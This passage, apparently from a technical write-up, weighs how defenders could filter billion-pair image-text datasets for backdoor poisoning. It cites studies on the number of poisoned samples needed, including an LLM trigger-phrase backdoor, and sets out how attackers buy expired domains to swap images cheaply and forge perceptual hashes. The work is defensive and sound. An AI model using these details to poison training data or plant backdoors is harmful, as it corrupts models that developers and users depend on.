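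*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* tested targeted poisoning at a much larger scale, on LAION-400M, which has about 408 million pairs. For each of ten ImageNet classes, the researchers chose 1,000 captions that named the class and replaced all their images with one unrelated picture. The trained model put six of the ten pictures in the intended class. In the same training run, the researchers paired another ten harmless pictures with the captions of unsafe images, and Stable Diffusion's safety filter then wrongly flagged nine. The attack for each picture used 0.00025% of the dataset.

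Targeted poisoning can therefore work among hundreds of millions of pairs, but the study reports results only for 1,000 images per target, so fewer might have been enough. Taken at face value, the published results suggest that the attack needs a roughly constant share of poisoned pairs. It worked 40% of the time with 3 poisoned pairs in 3 million, 20% with 15 in 15 million and 60% with 1,000 in 408 million, or between 1 and 2.5 per million. None of these attacks had a reusable trigger, so they provide little evidence about backdoors.

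The clearest evidence that an attack needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset, comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

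This result may not carry over to CLIP. A language model learns from each document by predicting its next word, while CLIP's loss on a pair depends on the other pairs in the batch. In most comparisons, Souly and colleagues enlarged the model along with the dataset. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the dilution.

The number of poisons needed to plant an image backdoor in CLIP seems to grow much more slowly than the dataset, at least up to 3 million pairs. A defender with a billion pairs should therefore plan for an attacker with a few hundred or a few thousand poisons. If attacks instead need a fixed share of the dataset, the defender will have used more resources than necessary but will not have missed a backdoor.

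### Training the detector on a sample

Planning for a few hundred poisons means the detector model takes a lot of compute to train. If the compute used on CC3M grows in proportion to the number of pairs, scoring a billion pairs takes about 435 GPU-hours on A100s and training the detector takes 43,500. With 1,000 GPUs, the training would take just under two days. The CC12M results suggest a slightly lower estimate of about 33,000 GPU-hours for a billion pairs, since each model took 400 for about 12 million. These estimates assume a ResNet-50 and 30 passes through the data.

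The scoring estimate also assumes that the GPUs never wait for images. The five billion images in LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes, so a billion might take up 100 terabytes. Reading them from storage could take longer than processing them.

Training the detector on a random 1% of the data would take only about 435 GPU-hours, and the detector could then score the whole dataset. This would probably work at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, because a sample of 10 million pairs would contain about 1,000 poisoned pairs. If the attacker planted only 300 in the whole dataset, the sample would contain about three, with a 5% chance of containing none. The detector would then have little chance of learning the trigger, but the final model would still train on every poisoned pair that the filter missed.

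| Poisons in a billion pairs | Expected in a sample of 10 million | Sample size expected to contain 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 100 | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 10 | 300 million |
| 300 | 3 | the whole dataset |

The figure of 300 is only a guide because it comes from datasets of up to 3 million pairs and one kind of patch. But the table shows that sampling saves the most compute when the attacker uses many poisons.

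One untested alternative is to divide the pairs by web domain instead of at random. With 100 groups of 10 million pairs, if an attacker has bought a single domain, all 300 poisons would be in one group, whereas a random split would put about three in each. Training a detector on each group would take about as much compute in total as training one on everything, but each detector could be trained separately on an ordinary compute cluster. An attacker could get around this by spreading the poisons over many domains, which would probably cost more.

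### Finding neighbours among a billion points

Comparing every image with every other would take 10¹⁸ distance calculations for a billion pairs. Comparing each image only with others in a random batch of 2,048 takes about 2 × 10¹², less than half of what an exact search of CC3M would need. Calculating the distances also takes far less computation than producing the embeddings. Comparing one 1,024-number embedding with 2,048 others takes about two million multiplications, while producing that embedding with a ResNet-50 takes roughly four billion.

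A defender could score each image against ten different random batches and average the results. A single batch may happen to contain no close neighbours of a clean image, which would make the image look like an outlier, and averaging would reduce the effect of such batches. Storing the embeddings would take about two terabytes at two bytes per number.

An approximate index is the usual way to search a whole dataset without calculating every distance. TraceGuard uses exact search for up to 30,000 examples and an index called HNSW for larger datasets. HNSW links each point to some of its neighbours and finds the points nearest a query by following links toward it. It visits only a small part of the dataset but sometimes misses a true neighbour.

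When the index misses a near point and returns a farther one, the k-dist can only stay the same or grow. Suppose a clean image and its neighbours all have a true k-dist of 0.80, so the image's SLOF is 1. If a miss raises the image's k-dist to 0.88 but its neighbours' values are correct, its SLOF rises to 1.1. Such errors in a small share of a billion searches could add millions of false alarms.

Even a perfectly accurate index of the whole dataset would let poisoned pairs show up as each other's nearest neighbors, which random batches prevent by separating them. With only 300 poisoned pairs in a billion, k would have to be at least 300 for a poisoned pair's k nearest neighbors to include a clean pair.

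Huang and colleagues suggest treating the batches as a stream and using a streaming version of LOF, such as iLOF, which updates the scores as new points arrive, or MiLOF, which also limits memory use. They did not test either. If a streaming method keeps old points, the poisons it has already seen could gradually fill the neighbourhoods of new ones, so the window should be short and the stream shuffled. Some datasets are already shuffled, such as CC12M, whose links are in random order so that images from one domain do not arrive together.

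TraceGuard needs the neighbours of each pair in the whole dataset, so it can't use small batches in the same way. With 591,753 examples, computing the embeddings and first scores took 79 to 107 minutes, depending on the encoder, and choosing what to delete took another 111 to 128. If both times grow linearly with the dataset, a billion pairs would take seven to nine months on the same hardware, although a defender could split much of the work between machines. In Li and colleagues' measurements, the time for the second stage grew more slowly than the dataset, but that can't continue indefinitely because the method has to sort and scan every example.

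### Clean pairs that look isolated

A larger dataset contains more examples of every rare subject, but a random batch of the same size does not. In a collection of a million captions, *ToxicTextCLIP* could not find 30 suitable captions for more than half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A subject with 30 pairs per million has 30,000 in a billion, which is plenty for a model to learn from, but a random batch of 2,048 pairs still contains 0.06 of them on average. Unless the images resemble those of more common subjects, each one looks as isolated in its batch as it would with a small dataset.

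Searching the whole dataset would group the 30,000 images together and give them ordinary scores, but it would do the same for 30,000 poisoned pairs, so density alone cannot distinguish a rare subject from a backdoor of the same size. A defender would need other evidence, such as whether the group's images are also close together in the embeddings of a frozen encoder that has not learned the trigger. Pictures of a rare bird would still be close together there, but photographs of unrelated things that share only a patch would be spread out.

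Images with captions in less common languages may have a similar problem. The filter scores only images, but the detector model learned to embed them partly from their captions. If the text encoder has seen few captions in Swahili, it may embed them poorly and pull their images into unusual parts of the embedding space, even if the photographs are ordinary. Huang and colleagues' datasets are mainly in English, so their results do not show how often this happens.

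TraceGuard provides some evidence that a filter can treat sources very unevenly, although it looks for different signs of poisoning. It deleted 41% of the CC3M pairs in Li and colleagues' clean mixed dataset, but only 5% when they tested CC3M alone. The loss depended on what else was in the dataset, and a billion pairs from the web come from many sources.

An overall deletion rate can hide such losses. Suppose 1% of a billion pairs have captions in one language, and a filter that deletes 10% of the dataset removes 40% of those pairs. That is 4 million of the language's 10 million pairs, but only 4% of all deletions. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet with English class names would probably not show the damage. A defender could find it by calculating the deletion rate for each language and domain, and by testing the final model on rarer subjects.

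Mass duplicates are less of a problem for random batches. An image would need nearly 8 million copies in a billion pairs to average 16 copies per batch of 2,048. A placeholder notice with a million copies would still look isolated, and deleting it does no harm. But a defender can't tell from a high score whether a repeated image is a placeholder or a targeted poison, since both pair one picture with many different captions. The captions can help, because a targeted poison's captions all name the same thing.

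### Links that change after filtering

Like CC3M, public datasets of this size are usually lists of links and captions. An attacker can buy an expired domain and replace its images, and anyone who downloads them later gets the replacements. The filter therefore has to run on the downloaded copy used for training. If someone else has published a filtered list of links, the images may have changed since they were checked.

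*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* reports that less than $60 a year could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset the researchers priced. In a list of a billion pairs, that would be 100,000 images. The study's table shows that $1,000 could buy at least 0.1% of COYO-700M and 0.12% of CC12M, but Huang and colleagues cite the study for a price of $10 and say that 0.1% would cost $10,000.

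These prices are for domains hosting any images, whatever their captions. The attacker can't edit the captions in the published list, so a banana backdoor requires domains whose images already have captions about bananas. In the experiment on LAION-400M, the researchers found 1,000 suitable captions for each of ten targets on domains that cost at most $1,000 in total, or at most $100 per target on average. If an attack needs a fixed number of pairs, a similar sum might be enough for a dataset of any size. If it needs a fixed share, such as 0.01%, an attack on a billion pairs requires 100,000 captions about bananas on domains that are for sale, and there may not be that many.

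A cryptographic hash can show whether an image has changed. The dataset's maintainer calculates this short code from each original file, and the user discards any download whose code differs. This blocks replaced images completely, but it also rejects harmless changes such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image whose hash matches the original's.

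Most changes to the images seem to be innocent. The researchers compared LAION-400M at its release with a copy downloaded nine months later and found that 183 million images had changed. They checked a few thousand of the domains and found nothing malicious. In CC3M, only one domain hosting more than ten images had both changed owners and begun to serve visibly different pictures. It belonged to someone who resells domain names, and it returned an advertisement for every image request.

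Keeping a filtered dataset up to date takes a lot of compute when this many images change. Scoring 183 million changed images would take only about 80 GPU-hours, but the defender would also have to retrain the detector model on the new data, because the old one has not learned any triggers that arrived with it. Downloading the images once, filtering that copy and keeping it takes less compute. A hash for each file can then show that nobody has altered it since. Hashes from before the filtering do not protect against poisons that were already there.
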